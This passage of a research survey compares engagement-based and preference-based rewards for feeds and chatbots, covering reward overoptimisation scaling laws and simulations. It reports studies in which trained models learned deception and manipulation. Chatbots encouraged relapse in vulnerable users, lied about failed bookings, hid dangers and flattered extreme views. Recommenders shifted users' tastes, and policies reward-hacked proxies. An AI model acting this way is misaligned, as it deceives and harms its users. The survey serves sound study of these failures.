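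That is correct for a single post, but a policy trained to maximise the total score over millions of views would give up as many as 468 expected likes to avoid one expected report. A designer who chose a weight of −234 so that reports would noticeably affect the ranking has also set that exchange rate, perhaps without meaning to. Such rates can be badly wrong, as Facebook's were after it changed its weights in 2018.

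Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, because doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of each release, the user Mick reports that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, while the weight for a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty for "not interested" therefore fell relative to a like, from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times.

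A weighted sum also scores each action separately. A reply from someone who liked the post is probably friendly, while one from someone who then muted the author probably isn't. The sum adds the same amount for the reply in both cases.

### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, replace the hand-set weights with an inference. They treat value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values a post and 0 if she doesn't, and score posts by

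$$P(V = 1 \mid \text{all her behaviours})$$

The logs never record V. To estimate it, designers need an anchor, which is one behaviour whose meaning they already know. On Twitter (now X), the researchers chose pressing the "See less often" button, and assumed that people hardly ever press it on a post they value.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose users press the button on 1% of posts and never on one they value, and designers assume that users value half of all posts. Users must then press it on 2% of the posts they don't value. If they press it on 0.8% of the posts they reply to, they must not value 40% of those posts, because 40% of 2% is 0.8%. If they press it on 0.2% of the posts they like, they don't value only 10% of those. A like is therefore stronger evidence of value than a reply, and the designers didn't have to choose a weight for either.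 Assuming a different share of valued posts would change the percentages but not their order.

The anchor has to meet four conditions. Designers must know how likely a user is to value a post when she gives this signal. Whatever else she did, her chance of giving it must differ between posts she values and posts she doesn't. The signal must not affect her other behaviours, which is plausible for a button that people usually press last. And once she has pressed it, her earlier behaviour must provide no further information about whether she values the post. For example, someone who opened the post before pressing the button must be as likely to dislike the post as someone who pressed the button straight away.

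The example also assumes that replying doesn't itself make a press more or less likely. When other behaviours do affect the anchor, designers need to know how common those behaviours are on valued and unvalued posts. Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated this by comparing posts shown at random with posts chosen by an algorithm, assuming that the algorithm's choices contained more valued posts. They warn that the method is rough. If the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, its posts would get more clicks for reasons unrelated to value, and the estimate would treat those clicks as a sign of value.

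On data from millions of users, the model gave a retweet more weight as evidence of value than a reply, and a reply more weight than a click. It can also learn what combinations of behaviours mean. The researchers assessed the method qualitatively because it was meant to measure something other than engagement, so a rise in engagement could not show whether it worked.

What "value" means depends largely on the choice of anchor. "See less often" identifies posts that annoy people enough that they open a menu. It would probably miss the problem Kleinberg and colleagues describe, because a user who keeps watching on a system 1 impulse has little reason to select that option, even if she later regrets the time she spent.

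### The predictors stay accurate

Ranking by predicted behaviour favours whatever the model overrates, as does training on a preference reward model. This happens even when the model's errors are small and equally likely to be too high or too low. Suppose 1,000 posts all have a true score of 0.10, and the predictor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. The top-ranked post will typically have a predicted score of about 0.165.

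A feed can correct mistakes of this kind quite cheaply by showing the post, recording that few people replied, and retraining on the new data. To correct them, a preference reward model needs new judgements, which usually cost money.

Retraining keeps the predictions of behaviour accurate, but it can't keep the behaviour informative, because creators also respond to the ranking. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who compete for a place in a feed. In one version, a post's engagement is the sum of its quality, which takes effort to produce, and its cheap tricks. If the platform could rank by quality alone, creators wouldn't use tricks. When it ranks by engagement, tricks raise a post's rank as much as the same amount of quality would.

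X seems to have met this problem with replies. According to Mick, X added labels in November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says that predicted replies to a labelled post do not count towards the post's ranking, although Mick could not confirm that this rule was already active. Posts that push people to reply do get replies, so the predictor is right about them. But those replies no longer show that people valued the post, and more data about who replies won't reveal this.

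### What someone wants and how well she pursues it

These problems all have the same source. What a person does depends both on what she wants and on how well she pursues it, and the logs record only the result. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users who differ in both respects can produce exactly the same distribution of session lengths. Suppose each item is worth 4 and time is still worth 1. One user has q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, so she has plenty to gain and good self-control. Another has q = 0.5 and p = 0.8, so she has less to gain and worse self-control. Both watch six items on average, and their session lengths have the same distribution because swapping p and q doesn't change it. But the first user gains 14 per session, while the second gains 2.

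*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the same choices can fit opposite preferences, which applies to scrolling as much as to raters' comparisons. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns R into behaviour. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning every night may want to scroll, may want to sleep and reliably do the opposite, or may want nothing at all and scroll out of habit. Observing her in new situations doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because they all predict the same behaviour in every situation.

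Preferring the simplest explanation can even favour the wrong one. Given a full description of a person's behaviour, it takes only a line or two more to say that she wants to do exactly that. A realistic account is longer because it has to describe both what she wants and her particular lapses of memory, attention and will.

In the museum study, children mostly looked at the first of the three objects on each topic, while adults looked at all three. The method therefore gave the first object a higher weight for children, 0.94 compared with 0.71 and 0.74 for the other two. The children may have liked the first object best, or they may have got bored and walked away. The method assumes that visitors pursue what they want fairly well, so it would treat boredom as a preference for the first object.

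The assumptions designers have to add can be simple. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are what the user really wants. Milli, Belli and Hardt assume that users never press "See less often" on posts they value. Either assumption rules out the account in which people want the opposite of what they pursue, without requiring a complete theory of human psychology.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that a small error in the model of how people behave can, in the worst case, lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. This can happen when choices are nearly certain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who picks A over B 99.9% of the time values A more by 6.9 points, while someone who does so 99.99% of the time values it more by 9.2. An error of less than a tenth of a percentage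 point in the assumed rate of mistaken choices therefore changes the inferred gap by a third.

They also found that, under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of behaviour. When those conditions hold, designers don't need a perfect model, and each improvement to it lowers the limit on the reward error. This is a good reason to think modest assumptions can be enough for a narrow question, such as whether a click or a retweet is better evidence of value. The result is less reassuring for a trained policy, because training searches for unusual cases in which a small error matters a lot.

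### Which version of the person counts

Even a perfect account of what someone wants today would not settle the matter if the policy can change what she wants. Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person's current preferences, θ, to the state that the system's actions can affect. The reward at each step is then R with a subscript θ, and designers must decide which θ to use. They could let the person judge each day by the preferences she has that day, or judge every day by her preferences at the start or at the end:

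$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t) \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_{\text{start}}}(s_t, a_t) \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_{\text{end}}}(s_t, a_t)$$

Suppose someone values a day of serious news at 5 and a day of angry posts at −2. After one day of angry posts, her tastes change and she values each such day at 8. Over ten days, the totals are:

| Whose preferences count | Serious news | Angry posts |
|---|---|---|
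| Hers on each day | 50 | 70 |
| Hers at the start | 50 | −20 |
| Hers at the end | 50 | 80 |

A policy that maximises the first row will change her tastes, as trained policies have done to simulated users. This can happen without anyone intending it, because people who are easier to please produce more reward. A shorter planning horizon can help. A policy that plans three days ahead chooses serious news, which earns a reward of 15 against 14 for angry posts. One that plans four days ahead chooses angry posts, which earn 22 against 20. But if angry posts also scored higher on the first day, even a policy that planned only one day ahead would choose them.

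Judging by her initial preferences would protect her here. If the angry posts were replaced with opera, which bored her on the first night but which she came to love, the numbers would be identical, yet many people would judge by her later preferences. The reward therefore doesn't distinguish being manipulated from acquiring a taste.

Another option is to judge by the preferences she would have developed without the system. These are hard to estimate for someone who has used a feed every day for ten years. People can also change for the worse without an algorithm's influence. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the objective. Each one either allowed influence that people would not want or was so cautious that it ruled out useful actions. They conclude that there may be no straightforward solution.

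The same problem affects preference reward models, although the way designers collect and update their data can change which version of a person's preferences the reward uses. If a company retrains its behavioural predictors every hour, as Meta can, the predictors track people's habits as the feed changes them, so the reward uses something close to each day's preferences. A reward model trained once and never updated keeps the standards that raters had when they made the comparisons. That makes it harder for a chatbot to raise its score by changing its users, but the model also won't account for changes that the users welcome. If the company later collects comparisons from long-time users to update the model, their answers will reflect whatever tastes they acquired from the chatbot.

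## Simulations in which the true objective is known

In a simulation, the experimenter writes down a true reward, hides it from the learner, trains the learner on a substitute such as a model fitted to comparisons, and then scores the resulting policy on the true reward. Nobody can check a chatbot's reward this way, because no formula exists for what its users want.

Simulations with a known true objective can show how many comparisons a method needs and when further training starts to do harm. If the policy scores badly, the fault lies in the substitute reward or the training, because the goal is known. But researchers must also write rules for how the simulated people behave. Simulated raters are often made to choose whichever option has the higher true reward, which assumes away most of the problems that theory raises about raters.

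### Games and robots with hidden scores

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used Atari games, which keep score, and simulated robots, whose rewards were formulas over distances, positions and speeds. They hid the scores and rewards from the learner. A robot task normally ends when the robot falls over, and the learner could infer from this that falling matters, so they also replaced the early endings with penalties that the learner had to discover from comparisons.

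Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared pairs of clips, taking three to five seconds per pair. In parallel runs, a program replaced the contractors and always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Compared with training on the true reward | Nearly as good on all | Clear learning on most, as good or better on some |
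| People compared with the program | Between half as efficient and equally efficient on most tasks | Similar or slightly worse on most |

Human feedback worked better than the program's feedback on Ant, a walking robot, apparently because the raters were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Human feedback also helped in Enduro, a racing game in which a learner that moves at random rarely passes another car and so gets little information from the score. Raters rewarded any progress towards passing, and the resulting policy beat a standard algorithm trained on the true score. Both cases fit the regret account of Knox and colleagues, since the raters seem to have given credit for what a clip was likely to lead to.

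In the game Q*bert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing. In Pong, when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys. The labels in that test came from the program, so human error was not the cause. The reward model had trained only on early play and had learned only part of the true reward. Collecting comparisons throughout training worked much better.

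These experiments showed that the method could work at a reasonable price. Five thousand labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost $25. The experiments are weaker evidence of how people compare with a perfect rater, because each human result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers provided the comparisons for two of the robot tasks.

### How far to push a reward model

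The Pong failure raises the question of how long a policy can be trained against a reward model before its true performance falls. Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of labels, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced them with a large reward model, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, with the higher-scoring reply always marked as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimised against them using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies from an unchanged policy and keeps the one that the smaller model scores highest.

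They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score, R, followed a simple formula for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α describes how fast real quality rises at first, and β how fast errors in the learned model eat into the gain. Both depend on the learned model and on the method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the formula can be read in numbers of replies. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it gives:

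| Replies sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The first ten replies bring most of the benefit. Sampling 60,000 replies instead of 1,000 yields a slightly worse selection, although the learned model scores it higher. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, or about 1,400 replies here, and would disappear at four times the KL divergence of that peak. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain would disappear at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000.

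Random error alone would not produce the decline. Suppose the learned score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. Further optimization would then keep raising the gold score, though only by half as much as the learned score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to replies unlike any in the learned model's training data, such as answers padded to unusual lengths. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a related condition in which very large errors are more common than very large true values. Selecting the highest scores then increasingly selects errors, and the true value can fall without limit.

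Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty, the usual defence against reward hacking, raised the learned score attainable at a given distance from the starting policy but not the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n does for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be applied to the other.

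These simulations measure the gap between a reward model and its labels. They can't reveal whether the labels are wrong, as human labels may be, because they treat the gold model's labels as right by definition. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand from earlier work that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A program that labels using the true reward would not have mistaken this for a real grasp.

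### What later work changed

Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same reinforcement-learning formula fits their curves too, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

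$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies. If reply quality follows a bell curve, even picking the best of these replies would give an expected quality only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. In the most favourable case, this ceiling is about 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by a little over a third. Separately, a policy with a KL budget of K can't gain more than √(2K) standard deviations, however good its data.

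In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can rise by about 2.3, which for best-of-n means sampling about ten times as many replies. A larger increase risks over-optimisation, and a smaller one wastes some of the data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of up to 4 billion. For their smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They selected and reweighted replies that a fixed model had already written, and have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or policy training.

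The decline can begin early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model learned legal reasoning from a substitute reward on questions with known answers. Between training steps 15 and 45 of 476, the average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end, the model cited more sources and wrote 86 more words per answer, and its accuracy on a larger test set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points. Gao's curves begin with an improvement, but here a KL limit based on those experiments would not have detected the early decline.

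*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes similar behaviour in models that work with images. The policies mention objects in a picture without having properly identified them, because the reward includes a bonus for citing evidence.

It remains unclear whether more capable policies over-optimise more. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that they peaked at almost the same distance. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) still lists that comparison as the finding on policy size, alongside an older result that more capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards.

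One remedy is to collect fresh comparisons, as the Pong results suggested. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance in k rounds instead of one, with a new reward model for each round, adds βd ln k to the gold score. Ten rounds would add 2.3βd, and ten more would add another 0.7βd. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead proposes training against a set of plausible rewards that correlate well enough with the true one, so that the policy can't exploit the errors of any single reward.

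### Comparisons that no person made

Recommendation seems a natural place to combine the two kinds of reward. Designers want people to keep coming back, but it is hard to measure how much any one video contributed to a visit three days later. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun et al., 2023) proposed learning such rewards from preferences instead of writing them by hand. A teacher would compare two stretches of users' histories, one with growing activity and the other with declining activity, and a Bradley–Terry model would turn the choices into a reward for each recommendation.

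In the experiments, a script generated the preferences, although the paper calls them human preferences and suggests collecting them through crowdsourcing. The researchers gave each session in the logs of about 100,000 users of a short-video platform a level from 0 to 5. For session length, the level was the number of requests in the session divided by that user's average, rounded down. Someone who averages 10 requests and makes 25 gets level 2, and anything below 10 gets level 0. A similar formula set the level for how soon the user came back. For each of 20,000 pairs of histories, the script added up the levels and marked the history with the higher total as preferred.

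The labels therefore contain no information about what users wanted that was not already in the engagement logs. The learned reward has the form of a preference reward model, but it is a behaviour-based reward, and the formula for the levels contains the designers' choices.

Xue and colleagues then scored each policy by the same levels on other users' logged sessions, giving more weight to sessions in which the policy would probably have made the same recommendations.

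| Goal | *PrefRec* | Best rival algorithm | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer sessions | 0.42 | 0.35 | 21% |
| More frequent visits | 1.77 | 1.14 | 55% |
| Both | 1.38 | 1.06 | 30% |

The competing methods also had no hand-designed rewards, so these margins reflect a better training algorithm and not an advantage of comparisons over hand-written formulas. The experiment does show that comparisons of whole histories preserved enough information about a slow, delayed measure to train a policy that scored well on it. This result does not establish whether people would have preferred the same histories, since a human teacher might also consider whether a user whose sessions keep getting longer is enjoying herself.

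### Users who change

In the experiments so far, the policy's behaviour did not change the people or programs giving feedback. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes respond to their feed. They represented tastes and posts as directions on a circle, and a user valued a post more the more closely it aligned with her taste. Over ten rounds, users chose from the posts the feed offered, and their tastes drifted towards those they expected the feed to serve well.

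All the users began with tastes near 130°. By design, users chose more predictably when their tastes were near certain other points on the circle, especially 270°. Predictable users are easier to please, so a feed could earn more by moving their tastes towards those points. The table shows the total value of what users chose, judged by three sets of tastes: those they had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with a feed that picked at random.

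| Policy | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The policy that planned ahead raised engagement by 31%, but by the users' original standards, their eventual choices were slightly worse than nothing. The policy that looked only at the next choice shifted users in the same direction, but less. Theory predicts both results, and the simulation shows that ordinary training finds such a strategy when one exists.

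The penalised policy got 30% less engagement than the policy that planned ahead without a penalty. Its high scores in the last two columns are partly to be expected, because its reward included those measures. More impressively, the penalty still worked when the policy trained on a model of users that the researchers had fitted to past choices, without access to the rules of the simulation. That policy scored 5.61 by initial tastes. The fitted model was less reliable for judging the policy that planned ahead without a penalty, estimating its score by initial tastes at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. A company that relied on this estimate would have thought the policy mildly good for people by their original standards.

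Carroll and colleagues say openly that they chose a set-up in which manipulation pays, and that not every real feed will have this property.

### Chatbots that single out the vulnerable

Training can also lead a chatbot to exploit its users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from simulated users. Each round collected conversations with the latest version, then trained it to write more like the replies that got a thumbs-up and less like those that got a thumbs-down. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also simulated the users' reactions in three of the four settings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated them in the fourth, where users sought advice on trying something harmful.

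| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Not hearing about an error | To claim success, or talk the user out of going |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after doing it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

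These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The researchers concede that the advice setting is unrealistic and that few people would reward a therapist for endorsing a relapse, so they varied the share of therapy users who reward bad advice. When only 2% did, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sound advice. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or over-dependent, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed such hints and the groups differed in other ways.

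This makes the harm hard to detect. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved scores on such tests but did little to stop the behaviour.

The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking but steered people away from booking at all, which is harder to notice.

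Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are safer than users in one respect, because the chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge a reply and so can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. With users, it can use the conversation and perhaps a stored profile to tailor its tricks to them. Testing longer conversations might have made the problem look worse, but training on up to ten turns was too unstable to find out.

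### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained a language model on a simulated audience's choices between competing messages. The model wrote two sales pitches for a product, two campaign statements for a candidate or two social media posts about a news story. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different life stories, who explained their thoughts and picked the message they preferred. They then trained the model on the majority's choice and, in one version, also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. They instructed the model to stay truthful.

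The next table gives results for the version that also learned from the audience's thoughts. Another AI model checked the messages for false or misleading claims, and human evaluators validated its accuracy.

| Model and task | Wins against its untrained self | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
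| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The increase is real, but on the same task Llama became more accurate while also winning more often. The abstract's election figures also need care, because they pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

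Qwen's sales pitches hardly won more often after training, but misleading claims in them increased about as much as in Llama's. Some of the increase may come from retraining a model on its own writing, regardless of what the audience prefers. Comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate this effect from that of audience preferences.

This experiment is the only one of the three on users and audiences that checked its simulated people against real ones. Real participants who saw pairs of Llama's sales pitches chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The check covers only one model and one task. It confirms that people liked the pitches, but not that they would have bought the product or accepted a false claim if they had known it was false.

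The audience in El and Zou's experiment was also asked which message it preferred. Its choices stand in for sales and votes, but preference reward models are trained on the same kind of comparison. The rise in false claims is therefore as much a warning about using stated preferences as about counting purchases.

### How much depends on the simulated people

The main simulation results for preference reward models rely on few assumptions about human psychology. A few hundred to a few thousand comparisons can be enough to learn a simple task. Even when every label is correct, optimising hard enough against the learned reward eventually lowers the true reward. Real raters make mistakes and can be fooled, so these simulations probably understate this problem.

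The results for behaviour and user feedback depend much more on what the experimenters built into the simulations. Carroll and colleagues included tastes that were easier to serve, and Williams and colleagues included users who reward bad advice. Training exploited both, which is good evidence of what training can do but little evidence of how common such opportunities are in real products. The 2% result weakens the objection that most people don't reward bad advice, because the problem requires only that some do and that the chatbot can identify them.

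None of these experiments trained both kinds of reward on the same simulated people. Most of the simulated raters had no weaknesses, while the simulated users were designed to have them. The results therefore don't show that comparisons are a safer source of reward than behaviour. If the raters had judged a booking by the chatbot's account of it, as the users did, a preference reward model would have learned to reward the same lie.

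However the users are simulated, their feedback reaches the policy together with information about them, whereas paid raters are normally anonymous. The protection that paid raters offer comes from this anonymity, not from the comparison format, so a company loses it by collecting comparisons from its own users with their histories attached.

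## Studies with recruited participants and conversation logs

Two versions of one study come closest to directly comparing the two kinds of reward on real people. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained small chatbots, each on a single signal such as how cheerful users sounded or how they voted, and had people rate them. The starting model had about 95 million parameters, roughly one-eightieth as many as the Llama model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users, and could use only the last five messages of a conversation. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about current models, but a similar comparison today would face the same difficulties.

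### One signal per chatbot

The researchers first put more than 40 chatbots, trained on film dialogue and Reddit conversations, on a website where people could talk to them, and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. The new bots then trained offline, meaning they learned only from these stored conversations. Storing conversations lets researchers decide afterwards what to count as reward.

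In offline training, a bot can come to overrate replies unlike any in the stored data, and no user is there to correct it. The researchers therefore used the KL penalty, with β = 2 in the earlier notation. Without it, a bot trained on a combination of the rewards asked a question in every message and made each message the maximum length of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Ninety Mechanical Turk workers then chatted with the finished bots for at least three turns each. They rated each bot from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so the total could range from 5 to 35. The table gives the totals with 95% confidence intervals.

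| Reward | How the researchers computed it | Total rating |
|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | Emojis that a classifier predicts for the user's message, weighted from negative to positive | 15.40 ± 1.49 |
| Questions | Half a point each for a question word and a question mark in the bot's message | 14.71 ± 1.63 |
| Words elicited | Number of words in the user's reply | 13.70 ± 1.44 |
| Improving sentiment | Whether the user's most positive moment came after the most negative one | 13.60 ± 1.63 |
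| Conversation length | Number of turns, with more credit for later messages | 13.57 ± 1.84 |
| Manual votes | Users' upvotes and downvotes on single messages | 13.00 ± 1.65 |
| Laughter | Number of times the user typed "ha" | 12.98 ± 1.60 |
| Similarity | Closeness in meaning between the user's message and the bot's reply | 12.43 ± 1.75 |

Jaques and colleagues concluded that implicit signals such as sentiment are a more scalable way than votes to learn what people prefer. The sentiment bot scored higher than the bot trained on votes, even though the scores came from asking people for their judgement, which might have been expected to favour votes.

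The statistical support is weak, though. The two intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't rule out a difference. If the two sets of ratings were independent, the gap would be 2.40 ± 2.22, which barely excludes zero. But sentiment was the best of eight rewards, and the highest of eight noisy scores is usually partly luck. Laughter, also an implicit signal, did no better than votes.

The experiment also didn't fairly test votes as a source for a preference reward model. It compared a plentiful signal with a scarce one, because users rarely pressed the voting buttons. The researchers told users about the buttons but didn't ask them to rate any particular message, so whether a message got a vote depended partly on the user's willingness to click, as with thumbs-up reactions. The researchers also used the votes directly as reward. They didn't show people pairs of replies or fit a Bradley–Terry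 model, which could have scored the messages nobody had voted on.

The more serious problem, acknowledged in a footnote, is that the trained bots got no better ratings than the starting model, though they drew more positive behaviour from users. In the later version of the study, the starting model's total was 18.59 ± 1.76, more than three points above the sentiment bot's.

### The second version

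In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 45,179 exchanges and a simpler starting model of 77 million parameters. Eighty workers rated the bots, this time after at least six turns.

The votes were too sparse to train on, but the researchers still used them to decide which behaviours to reward. They computed 30 candidate measures and kept those that were higher for messages with upvotes than for messages with downvotes, which ruled out conversation length.

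| Reward | Total rating |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.03 ± 1.93 |
| Less repetition by the bot | 15.48 ± 1.97 |
| Words shared with the user's message | 14.60 ± 2.00 |
| Manual votes | 14.53 ± 1.96 |
| User sentiment | 14.40 ± 2.25 |
| User laughter | 14.28 ± 1.96 |
| Questions | 14.05 ± 2.14 |
| Similarity in meaning | 12.85 ± 1.77 |
| Positive sentiment in the bot's own messages | 12.05 ± 1.91 |

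The advantage of sentiment over votes had disappeared. Jaques and colleagues still describe user sentiment as producing the highest-quality bot. That bot did score highest on the single question about quality (2.60 against 2.53 for votes), but the gap is too small to be meaningful with intervals of about half a point.

The best of the trained bots learned from a penalty for repeating words, which was computed from its own text rather than from human judgements or user behaviour. Training had made the other bots repetitive, probably because they settled on the few kinds of message that had earned high rewards in a small dataset. Oddly, raters didn't find this bot much more diverse than the others, and it gained mostly on empathy and fluency.

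In the 2020 figures, user behaviour also failed to match ratings. The bot that learned to sound positive itself drew the most positive behaviour from users of any bot in the table but got the lowest rating, so a company that looked only at its logs would have picked the bot people liked least. People may simply respond cheerfully to a bot that sounds cheerful.

The choice of user behaviour to train on also matters. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) found that training on signals of conversation length tended to make a chatbot's messages more controversial and unfriendly, while training on users' sentiment or reactions tended to make them less so.

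### Complaints and praise in chat logs

Users of current chatbots point out errors, rephrase their requests, and occasionally say thank you. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studies such follow-up messages in two public collections. WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people try out and compare models.

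Liu and colleagues labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of them, nearly all of it negative. *WildReward* (2026) reports much less feedback in WildChat. An AI model sorted 10,000 follow-ups and found no explicit feedback in 82% of them, complaints in 17%, and praise in about 1%. The gap is partly because Liu and colleagues count rephrased requests and requests for clarification as negative feedback. WildReward's model may also have missed some feedback. When Liu and colleagues tested an AI classifier against their own labels, it found only 36% of the messages they had marked.

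Praise was a poor guide to quality. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were congratulating the model for complying with a jailbreak, and a policy rewarded for praise would learn to comply more often. Most complaints seem to have been about bad answers. Complaints can also mislead when users object to correct refusals, but refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere.

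Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. GPT-4o-mini rewrote replies that had drawn complaints, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint, and the researchers trained two smaller models on each set of rewrites. Models trained on the rewrites that used the complaint scored higher in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by people, but lower in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. With WildChat data, using the complaint raised Mistral-7B's score from 5.77 to 6.32 on MT-Bench and lowered it from 51.7 to 31.8 on WildBench. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess what people left unsaid may follow detailed instructions less closely.

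Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the way researchers evaluate user feedback. They had models revise replies that real users had complained about. A larger model resolved the complaint in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 89% after seeing it, while a smaller model did so in 26% and 53%. Yet an AI judge picked the revision informed by the complaint only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one, in cases where only that revision had fixed the problem.

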